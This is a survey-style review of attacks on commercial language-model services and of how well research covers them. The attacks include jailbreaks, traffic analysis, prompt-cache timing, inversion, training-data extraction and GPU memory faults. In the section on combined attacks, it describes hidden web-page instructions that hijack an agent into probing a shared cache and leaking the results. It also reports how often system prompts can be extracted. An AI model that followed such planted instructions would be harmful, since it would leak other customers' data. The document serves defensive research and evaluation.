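Running a separate engine for each group of customers limits memory faults and stops the groups from timing each other's cached prompts. It doesn't prevent jailbreaks, because jailbreakers attack through their own accounts. The table compares the attacks on these and other points. A complete fix would block every version of an attack, including unpublished ones. The costs come from particular tests and give only a rough sense of scale.

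| Attack | Position needed | Cost to the attacker | Who is harmed | Could the victim notice? | Complete fix? | Cost of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | An account | Minutes to hours of expert work, sometimes more | Mostly third parties | No, but the provider sees the prompts | No | Partial defences add computation and refuse some harmless requests |
| Traffic analysis | A point on the victim's network route | Thousands of recorded replies to train a classifier | Users | No | Nearly: equal packets at a fixed rate, though reply length may still show | Up to 230 times as much data |
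| Cache timing | An account that shares a cache with the victim | One to a few hundred requests per guess | Other customers | No, but the provider could spot repeated guesses | Yes: separate caches | 5% to 38% of throughput |
| Processor leaks | A program on the same machine, or control of it | Minutes to hours of preparation | Users | Rarely | Only for particular leaks | Up to 35% of processor performance for one of them |
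| Output inversion | An account; for some methods, also the weights | Dozens to thousands of queries | Developers with secret prompts; model owners | Rarely, since the queries can look ordinary | No, because replies depend on the prompt | Removing probabilities blocks only some methods |
| Vector inversion | A copy of the vectors and use of the model that made them | Seconds to hours per text | Authors of the texts | No | Only keeping the vectors secret | Computing on encrypted vectors is too slow for language models |
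| Training-data extraction | An account, usually with the opening of the text | About $1 to $120 per book | Authors and people named in the data | No | Only leaving the text out of training | Whatever the model would have learned from it |
| Memory faults | A program on the same machine, often with the weights | Hours of work on suitable hardware | Users and model owners | Sometimes, from wrong replies or hardware errors | Only separating customers' memory | Less sharing of GPUs |

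### Who can attack and who gets hurt

A jailbreaker needs only an account, and the people most at risk are usually outside the conversation, such as the potential victims if a model gives someone usable help with a biological weapon. Traffic analysis and processor leaks mainly endanger the person using the model, and they require access that most people don't have, though internet providers and governments do. *Whisper Leak* particularly emphasizes the risk to people in places where just discussing certain subjects is dangerous.

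An account is also enough for training-data extraction, much output inversion and some cache timing, so the division isn't clean. But cache timing has become harder for outsiders. Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Isonomy* that providers restricted cache sharing to a single account after an audit found sharing between users at seven of 17 services. An attacker now needs a way into the victim's account, such as a stolen key or a reseller that pools its clients. In a test on the researchers' own servers, an attacker inside the account picked the victim's prompt out of eight candidates 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing.

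Victims would rarely notice these attacks. An eavesdropper only records packets, and someone with a stolen database of embeddings can work on it offline. A provider has a better chance of catching an attacker who reconstructs a prompt through the cache because, Yan and Zhang argue, ordinary users don't produce the pattern of repeated guesses that Mirage counts.

### What a guarantee looks like

A defence closes a side channel completely if the attacker's observations have the same distribution whatever the secret is. Sun and Xiao define this for cache timing. Let $Z_h$ be the time at which the service releases the first token when the guessed text is in the cache, and $Z_m$ the time when it isn't. The defence is $\varepsilon$-secure if

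$$\mathrm{TV}(Z_h,Z_m)=\max_A\,\bigl|\Pr(Z_h\in A)-\Pr(Z_m\in A)\bigr|\leq\varepsilon,$$

where $A$ is any set of possible times. If hits and misses are equally likely, an attacker who sees one release time guesses correctly with a probability of at most $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 55%. The service doesn't have to know which texts are sensitive or how the attacker will choose a guess.

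A jailbreak defence can't work this way, because a useful reply has to depend on the prompt. The defence has to judge whether a request is harmful, and the attacker can keep rewording it.

The guarantee against a side channel covers only the quantity named in its definition. A provider may also settle for a partial fix, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with random padding.

### Leaks that come from saving work

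Prefix caching, speculative decoding and skipping inactive neurons all save time by doing less work on some texts than on others. Because the time saved itself reveals information about the text, these methods are the hardest test of the claim that closing a side channel adds a known overhead.

Removing the optimizations that two of the attacks exploit would add substantial delay or computation. Yan and Zhang say prefix caching cuts response time by up to 73%, so without it the first token could take 3.7 times as long (1 / 0.27). Jo and colleagues, who attacked software that skips inactive neurons, cite a 32% reduction in computation for one model, OPT-6.7B. Restoring the full computation would increase the work by about 47% (1 / 0.68).

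A provider can keep most of the gain from sharing cached text between customers if it hides that gain from them. Sun and Xiao's system, Isonomy, does this by delaying replies that use other customers' cached text. Their earlier design did the same, but Isonomy works across several machines. To set the delay, it determines which machine would have handled the request without that text.

Isonomy kept 98% of the throughput of an unprotected cache under full load when it isolated every request. Separate caches for each account kept 95% or 80%, depending on how much text the accounts had in common. The 90th-percentile time to first token rose by at most 0.25 seconds. A classifier couldn't distinguish cache hits from misses beyond measurement noise. Even without protection, the classifier's advantage on long prefixes was 0.17 to 0.22, so a single probe on these busy servers would have been right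 at most 61% of the time.

The design assumes that customers can't detect the saved time through other requests, the way the listener attack did on a single vLLM server. Sun and Xiao tested this assumption on services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sent either a 64-token prompt or one of at least 98,000 tokens and checked whether short requests sent around the same time slowed down. They found no effect beyond noise. For a single listener, the attacker's advantage in detecting a cache hit is at most 0.074, according to the results. The limit is much looser for a burst of 16 listeners, at about 0.30 on Google's service, so the test doesn't rule out a moderate leak there.

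A fixed sending rate could hide speculative decoding's timing in a similar way. The provider would still save computation, but users would wait longer for easy passages. The contrast with jailbreaks therefore still holds, despite the slower service.

Efficiency settings can also weaken refusals. Some versions of speculative decoding accept the small model's drafts more freely for speed. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this barely affects results on standard usefulness tests but sharply raises attack success rates. One wrongly accepted token near the start of a reply can turn a refusal into an answer, so the paper's defence checks early tokens more strictly.

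### Evidence of use outside the laboratory

People use jailbreaks outside research. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) cites news reports of jailbreaks and a study that collected real jailbreak prompts from online forums.

Cloudflare reported that it had seen no malicious use of traffic analysis against its service, only tests by the researchers who discovered the token-length leak. This is weak reassurance, because an eavesdropper on a café's Wi-Fi sends nothing to Cloudflare's servers. The company's own tests are better evidence of how practical the attack is. Its engineers reproduced the researchers' examples, but accuracy varied considerably when they changed the model or the prompt. Cloudflare also points out that an eavesdropper can't check a reconstructed reply against the real one, so can't tell a nearly perfect sentence from one with only the conjunctions right.

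The published results described in earlier sections for cache timing, processor leaks, both kinds of inversion, memory faults and training-data extraction come from researchers' tests and include no documented attack on an unsuspecting user. Researchers have made training-data extraction work on commercial chatbots. How often anyone uses these attacks in secret is unknown. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than ordinary security incidents, but its survey predates ChatGPT.

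### What companies let outsiders do

Unrealistic assumptions about access may explain part of the gap between research and practice. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They compared the answers, collected between April and July 2023, with the assumptions behind six widely studied attacks, including membership inference and copying a model through its outputs. Each attack was possible against some of the participants' systems, but papers often assumed the attacker had more access than is realistic.

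Access tended to be all or nothing. About a third of participants (32.8%) let outsiders send queries and see the outputs, while a quarter gave no access to the data, the model or its outputs. Of all participants, 36.5% allowed no outside queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Of 40 papers on copying models, 25 described attacks that needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12% of participants reported a limit in that range. The gap between research and practice was larger for attacks that tamper with training data. In 13 of 16 papers on these attacks, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the data, yet only 6.6% of participants said that outsiders could access theirs.

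Several attacks on language models, including the token-by-token cache attack and the attack on a memorisation filter, would also exceed a limit of 100 queries. Commercial chatbots are different because their providers sell queries. The survey provides little direct evidence about them because Grosse and colleagues didn't recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. None of its six attacks was a side channel, either. The survey is more useful here as a reason to ask how many queries an attack needs and who would let the attacker send them.

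### Simpler leaks

Many chatbot websites send users' words to other companies without any attack, so someone worried about privacy might reasonably consider these attacks a distraction. Ordinary software faults also leak private data. Moia and colleagues mention a flaw in open-source code used by ChatGPT that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details.

Others are part of the website's normal operation. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined 42 chatbot platforms in May 2026, including 17 that specialised in education, health or law. They found that 21 sent conversation titles to third-party trackers, which are scripts that record visitors' behaviour for advertising or analysis, and nine sent the exact prompt. Both counts appear to include the service iAsk twice, because the researchers tested its education and health versions separately,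 but this barely changes the result.

The leak happens because a chatbot site typically gives each conversation its own page, with a title based on the user's question. For the biopsy question, the title might be "Atypical cells in biopsy". The tracker reads the title, as it would on a shop's product page, and sends it to the tracker's owner. On all nine platforms that the researchers examined in more detail, opening an earlier conversation was enough to send its title. You.com put the whole prompt in the web address, where any tracker could read it.

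Trackers often received the user's identity as well. Of the 13 general-purpose platforms that leaked conversations, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, sometimes in scrambled form. In eight cases, the same company received both the conversation data and the email address. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the conversation's title and the user's email address to Meta and ByteDance in the same request.

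An earlier study, *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen shared some information with third parties, and three sent readable parts of both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records what appears on a visitor's screen. Bekos and colleagues later found only titles leaking from two of those three, Genspark and ChatOn. Either the sites had changed or the two methods detected different things.

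Both studies used the researchers' own accounts on websites and recorded what trackers received, so they don't show what the companies did with the data. Bekos and colleagues also accepted every consent request and tested from one place in the United States. Even so, the studies are firmer evidence of exposure than any laboratory attack, because the tracker receives the actual words, often with a name attached, while a traffic classifier gives only a probability that a conversation concerns one topic.

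Tracker leaks are also easy to fix. ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers before the researchers' follow-up tests, and TheLawGPT fixed its leak by changing a setting. Users can block the scripts themselves, and Jazlan and colleagues found that private chat modes substantially reduced tracking. For most users and providers, trackers therefore deserve attention before packet sizes.

Removing trackers wouldn't protect someone whose government monitors the network. Google's Gemini site contacted no third parties in the study of 20 chatbots, yet in the *Whisper Leak* tests, encrypted replies from Gemini models revealed a good deal about the conversation's topic.

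### Attacks in combination

One attack can provide the access that another needs. Sun and Xiao describe an agent reading a web page with hidden instructions that make it send guesses to the cache and pass the results to the attacker. The attacker has no account with access to that cache, but the agent does, so the prompt attack gets around the restriction meant to keep outsiders away from the side channel.

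Each kind of attack can help with the other. Packet patterns can reveal which model is in use, and a recovered system prompt shows which rules the developer added. Either would help an attacker choose a jailbreak. A jailbreak can also make training-data extraction possible, as it did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

Blocking one step stops an attack that needs every step to work. Suppose hidden instructions take control of an agent 40% of the time and the cache attack that follows works 98% of the time, so the combination succeeds about 39% of the time. Better training might reduce how often the instructions take control, but nobody can guarantee by how much. Isolating each request reduces the cache attack's success rate to about the level of guessing, however the attacker words the instructions. The agent could still reveal anything in its own conversation.

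## How much research and testing each kind of attack has received

Calling an attack underexplored can mean that few papers discuss it, that researchers have no shared benchmark for it, that hardly anyone has repeated the experiments, that few tests have used live commercial services, or that developers don't routinely test for it. An attack can be underexplored in one of these senses but not another. *Whisper Leak* tested 28 commercial models in 2025, before anyone had published a common dataset for attacks on encrypted traffic. Membership inference has shared benchmarks, but they use open models because many companies don't disclose what they trained their chatbots on.

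A paper's claim that its subject is neglected is weak evidence, because the claim also helps justify publishing the paper. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) begins by noting that research on training-data extraction often uses a single model or a fixed prompt. That is true of some studies, but in the same year Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models and varied the prefix length. Counts that cover many attacks are better evidence, although they also have problems.

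### An audit of 932 papers

The largest count comes from *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They took 932 papers, dated from 2023 to the first half of 2026, from the *Language Model Security Database*, a public collection run by Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing language models. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the attacks discussed in each paper, including those the paper only cited. It found no attack within the study's scope in 69 papers. The other 863 contained 6,366 mentions of attacks, which the researchers merged into 2,521 distinct attacks.

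| Category | Papers | Mentions | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 712 | 2,869 | 1,350 |
| Prompt injection | 192 | 472 | 267 |
| Information disclosure | 55 | 101 | 84 |
| Service disruption | 49 | 134 | 103 |
| Interference with how the model chooses tokens | 44 | 82 | 62 |
| Methods for generating attacks | 606 | 2,465 | 492 |

Of the 863 papers, 83% mention jailbreaking and 6% mention information disclosure, and a paper can count towards more than one category. Information disclosure covers the theft of system prompts, training data and model details, which includes much of what inversion attacks are used to recover. Papers that mention jailbreaking name four jailbreak attacks on average, while those that mention information disclosure name fewer than two attacks of that kind.

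Iyer and colleagues also drew up a taxonomy of 507 types of attack, sorted by the attacker's goal. Of these, 377 (74%) aim to get around safety training, 68 to hijack a system or its tools, 35 to steal information and 27 to disrupt the service. These figures are weaker evidence than the paper counts, because no paper in the collection mentions 106 of the types. The researchers added those from other security literature or by working out what an attacker could do.

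The number of entries also depends on how finely a subject is divided. Jailbreaking has 79 entries for obfuscation and evasion alone. Training-data recall has two entries, although it covers both membership inference and word-for-word extraction, each with a substantial literature.

The share of distinct attacks in the papers that aimed to get past safety training fell from 92% in late 2023 to 74% by early 2026. Attacks that hijack agents and other systems made up most of the difference, growing from 5% to 16%. Attacks that steal information or disrupt services grew from about 3% to about 10% combined. The 92% figure comes from only 42 papers, so it is less certain than the later figures.

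### What the audit could not count

The audit covers attacks made through a model's input interface, without access to its weights. It therefore largely excludes traffic analysis, processor leaks, memory faults and the theft of stored vectors, however many papers discuss them. For example, an eavesdropper who records packets sends the model nothing, and a Rowhammer program changes the weights directly. Cache timing fits better because the attacker submits guesses as prompts. Iyer and colleagues made a few exceptions for attacks that happen while a model is running, but only one of the 507 entries requires physical access to hardware.

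Promptfoo's database may also miss research on processors and memory, which often appears at hardware and systems conferences that a collection about jailbreaks and prompt injection is less likely to cover. The database has no published criteria for including papers. Iyer and colleagues checked its completeness against the references of an independent survey of attacks on agents. The database had eight of the 26 eligible attack papers that the survey cited. With so small a sample, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 50%. Coverage of side channels could also be quite different, since the survey was about agents.

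The researchers point out that their taxonomy includes every technique from the 18 missing papers, because papers in the collection cited them. That is a reasonable defence of the taxonomy, but it doesn't correct the count of papers on each subject.

They are also wrong to argue that if the database favours popular subjects, the neglected ones must be even more neglected than the audit reports. That bias would make neglected subjects look more neglected than they are. Suppose researchers have published 80 papers on jailbreaks and 20 on side channels, and a database collects half of the jailbreak papers but only a quarter of the side-channel papers. It then holds 40 and 5, so side channels seem to make up 11% of the research when they make up 20%.

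Gemini, the language model that classified 95% of the distinct attacks, made some errors, though probably not enough to change the overall picture. Human experts checked 200 of its decisions and accepted 92%, but they accepted only 11 of the 15 on information disclosure, which was among the hardest categories to sort. In a separate check of 13 papers, Gemini missed nine of 85 attacks, all of them lesser-known. Even if the true number of papers on information disclosure were double the reported 55, jailbreaking would still have more than six times as many.

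### Peer-reviewed papers and database tags

*Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Singh and Gupta, 2026) mapped which keywords tend to appear together in a different collection, 410 papers from two large indexes of academic publications, mostly from 2022 to 2025. "Jailbreak" was strongly linked to the rest of the field, while privacy terms such as "membership inference" and "differential privacy" were strongly linked to one another but only weakly to everything else. Singh and Gupta call privacy a *niche* theme, meaning that it is well developed internally but poorly connected to other themes. This suggests that people who study privacy attacks and people who study jailbreaks seldom use each other's work, not that privacy is neglected.

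The study can't show how much research exists on side channels, because its search required at least one of eight terms, including "jailbreak", "membership inference" and "model inversion". A paper on packet sizes, cache timing or Rowhammer would qualify only if it also used one of those terms. No one screened the papers by hand, so some may mention an attack only in passing. The labels also need some caution, because the discussion calls prompt injection one of the field's driving themes, but the map places it among the themes that are either emerging or declining.

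Promptfoo's tags give a rough idea of what is in the database the audit used. In September 2026, it had 985 entries, including 114 tagged as data privacy, 101 as extraction and 23 as prompt leaking. Some entries have more than one tag, so these numbers can't be added together.

Promptfoo's side-channel tag also covers other kinds of attack. Of ten entries listed under it, four concern the privacy of shared prompt caches. The others include identifying which model a service runs, copying a model from its logits, and exploiting agents that check a file and use it later without checking again. None of the ten is about packet sizes or leaks from processors. A count of entries under this tag would therefore include several unrelated attacks and could miss many side-channel attacks.

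The database's growth is also a poor guide to the growth of research. Iyer and colleagues date 305 of their papers to the first half of 2026, although their reference list shows they consulted the database on 10 April. By 9 September, the database had only about 50 more entries than the audit had papers. Research is unlikely to have slowed that abruptly. The ten newest entries in Promptfoo's data feed have analysis times within seven minutes of one another, so the maintainers seem to add papers in batches.

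Work on the other attacks continued after the audit ended. By September 2026, GPUHammer had at least four successors. The audit also predates GPUThor, the KVGov defence for shared caches and the common dataset of encrypted traffic.

### Benchmarks

The audit's best-known finding is about which attacks public benchmarks cover. Iyer and colleagues arranged the attacks in a grid, with the four goals as rows and six kinds of defence that an attack might get around as columns. They then checked which of the 24 cells were covered by six public benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks (HarmBench, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) measure jailbreaks. The other two, InjecAgent (1,054 test cases) and AgentDojo (629), measure whether planted instructions can take control of an agent.

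Together, the six benchmarks cover six cells of the grid. None covers the column for attacks on a model's internals, which includes embedding inversion, membership inference and side-channel probing. The benchmarks also leave out the row for disrupting a service, although one published attack makes models generate up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while still answering correctly.

The six covered cells make up 25% of the taxonomy's 24 cells but contain 409 of its 507 entries, or about 80%. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure because the higher one mostly reflects where researchers have already concentrated. Their choice is right for someone worried about a stolen database of embeddings, because a benchmark that covers every known jailbreak would not help that person.

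Two details suggest that the grid is less reliable than it looks. The paper says that its three main benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, have no cells in common, but its own table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells. One of those cells, for stealing information through planted instructions, has no entries in the taxonomy, even though both benchmarks test that attack and InjecAgent has 32 data-stealing instructions. The audit must have missed the attack in the literature or filed it elsewhere.

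The audit's more important limitation is its choice of benchmarks. All six measure jailbreaks or prompt injection, so it isn't surprising that they leave out membership inference. Researchers had shared tests for membership inference, although the early ones were flawed. The audit shows that the standard jailbreak benchmarks don't measure privacy attacks, but it doesn't show that there is no standard way to measure them.

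Researchers can also use the existing benchmarks to test some attacks on a model's internals. Iyer and colleagues compare two attacks on AdvBench requests. The gradient-based search introduced with the benchmark succeeded on 69% of them, and an attack that suppresses the logits of refusal words succeeded on 96%. A list of forbidden requests works for both attacks because both try to make the model comply with such requests. It doesn't work for embedding inversion, where the result depends on how much of a hidden text the attacker recovers, or for memory faults, where it depends on the memory chip.

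Jailbreak researchers also have far more shared data. Hong and colleagues released JailbreakDB, which combines 445,752 distinct jailbreak prompts, each with its system prompt, and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14 sources. The 2026 traffic dataset has 60,000 interactions, all recorded on one research group's server. Researchers can produce more jailbreak data mostly by writing or collecting text. A useful traffic recording has to capture how a particular service behaves, and it goes out of date when the provider changes how it sends tokens.

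### Repeating the experiments

Researchers have studied some jailbreaks thoroughly. Iyer and colleagues found the gradient-based search from the AdvBench paper in 376 papers, under 29 names, and AutoDAN, another automated attack, in 259 papers, under 11 names. Many of these papers only cite the attacks, so the counts overstate how often researchers reran them. But teams such as Mazeika's and Hong's did run many published jailbreaks under the same conditions. The inconsistent naming can also make a variant look like a new discovery.

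Repeating tests helps only if researchers record what they tested. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine common pitfalls. Every paper had at least one pitfall, fully or partly, and authors had discussed only 15.7% of the definite or likely cases.

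The most common pitfall was *model ambiguity*, a failure to identify exactly which version of a model the researchers used. It fully affected 73.6% of the 72 papers, and none of the affected papers discussed it. In 47.2% of the papers, the researchers drew at least some conclusions about models they hadn't tested. Evertz and colleagues call this the *surrogate fallacy*. Many of these papers also had model ambiguity.

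To test how much the version matters, researchers hid a secret key in a model's instructions and tried to extract it with 16 kinds of prompt attack, making 1,000 attempts per version.

| Model | Version | Attacks that revealed the key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 | 4.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 | 16.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B, rounded to four bits | Copy from Ollama | 15.5% |
| CodeLlama 7B, rounded to four bits | Copy from TheBloke | 58.2% |

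Ollama and TheBloke are two sources of ready-to-run open models. A paper that described its model only as "CodeLlama 7B, four-bit" could report a success rate of 15% or 58%, depending on which source it used, and a team repeating the experiment might wrongly conclude that the original researchers had made a mistake.

The study doesn't show whether side-channel research is more or less careful than jailbreak research, because it doesn't report side channels separately. Only a little over half of the 72 papers are about the security or safety of language models. The rest use the models for other work, such as finding flaws in software. Some pitfalls are also hard to avoid, since an outsider can't check, for example, whether a company trained its model on a particular test set.

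Still, the same problems matter for the other attacks. Most experiments on prompt inversion and memory faults used small open models, so their success rates can't be assumed to apply to a leading commercial model. Side-channel studies need to report more than the model's name, because results may also depend on the serving software, the processor and the provider's settings at the time. A change in one of these may be why Carlini and Nasr's timing attack suddenly stopped working on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

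Several teams have also repeated work on side-channel and inversion attacks. Seputis and colleagues confirmed two of the three main Vec2Text results, Cloudflare reproduced examples of the token-length attack, and Yan and Zhang ran three cache attacks side by side. Each of these useful checks comes from one team, whereas jailbreak researchers can compare several large evaluations.

### Live services and developers' own tests

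The table rates each kind of attack in all five senses, based on the studies in earlier sections and the counts above. "None" means none among those studies.

| Attack | Papers | Shared benchmark | Repeated by other teams | Tests on live services | Developers' own testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Very many | Several | Often | Many | Extensive and partly public |
| Traffic analysis | Few | One, without padded or batched traffic | Partly | Broad: 28 models in one study | Some; most fixes followed outside reports |
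| Cache timing | Few, but growing | None | Yes, on research servers | Caching audits, but no theft of a stranger's prompt | Some providers document separate caches |
| Processor leaks | Few | None | None | None | Unclear |
| Output inversion | Some | None | Yes, as comparisons in later papers | Mostly older OpenAI models | Interfaces changed after outside reports |
| Vector inversion | Some | None | Yes, for Vec2Text | Commercial embedding models, but no live database | Unclear |
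| Training-data extraction and membership inference | Many | Yes, for membership inference | Yes | Extraction from four chatbots | Unclear, apart from filters and refusals |
| Memory faults | Few, but growing fast | None | Yes, for bit flips on one graphics card | None | Nvidia issued advice after outside reports |

The evidence is weakest for attacks that exploit processor leaks. The published attacks are quite detailed, but each uses a different processor, software and measure of success, and no other team has confirmed the main results. The evidence for memory-fault attacks has similar gaps, except that several groups have flipped bits on the same graphics card.

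The lack of live tests may reflect the difficulty of running them rather than a lack of interest among researchers. Anyone can test a jailbreak from their own account without involving another customer. A side-channel attack needs a victim, so researchers usually act as both attacker and victim, as Song and colleagues did with their document summariser. This can show that a service leaks, but not how hard it is to find a stranger's request at the right moment. Memory faults are harder still to test responsibly, because an attack like GPUThor can disable the graphics card and interrupt other people's work on a shared machine.

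Researchers can get around some of these difficulties. According to Promptfoo's summary, *KeyPooling* studied gateways that pass several customers' requests to a provider under one identity. The researchers set up the pooled customers themselves, so they could test real commercial caches without touching anyone's private prompts. They observed cache reuse between these customers in five configurations, through two providers' interfaces, which supports Sun and Xiao's warning about resellers.

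One reason researchers have done so little live testing of inversion on hidden system prompts is that attackers can often get the prompt by asking, without training an inverter. Promptfoo describes a study of 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, in which 1,064 revealed at least some of their prompt in response to adversarial questions. The rate was between 81.0% and 93.5% on every platform. The same work provides LeakBench, a shared benchmark for direct requests for system prompts, but there is no shared benchmark for inversion. An inverter could still help against an application that refuses to reveal its prompt.

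Developers' own testing is the hardest of the five to judge, because companies don't have to publish it. Some of their jailbreak testing is public, such as Anthropic's red-teaming of its classifiers. Outside organisations such as UK AISI and FAR.AI also test leading models for jailbreaks, which gives developers another reason to test for them before release.

Most of the known fixes for the other attacks began with a report from outside. Cloudflare says that after it learned of the token-length attack, it added random padding to its own model service and then to its gateway, which customers can place in front of models hosted elsewhere. Microsoft is a partial exception. Its own researchers studied the leak in *Whisper Leak*, and the company then padded the traffic of models on its cloud.

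*Input Extraction*, part of a guide to AI security from the American research organisation RAND, rates both the difficulty and the consequences of extracting a model's inputs as moderate to high. It notes that attackers can do this with or without access to the model's internals. A company that follows the guide would know about the threat, but its inclusion doesn't mean that anyone has tested for it.

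Some leaks would be fairly easy to test for routinely. A provider could check whether customers share a cache by sending the same prompts from two accounts and comparing the response times. It could also record its own encrypted replies and check whether packet sizes still vary with the text. Both checks would be worth repeating whenever the serving software changes, because an update meant to make replies faster can reopen a leak even if the model stays the same.
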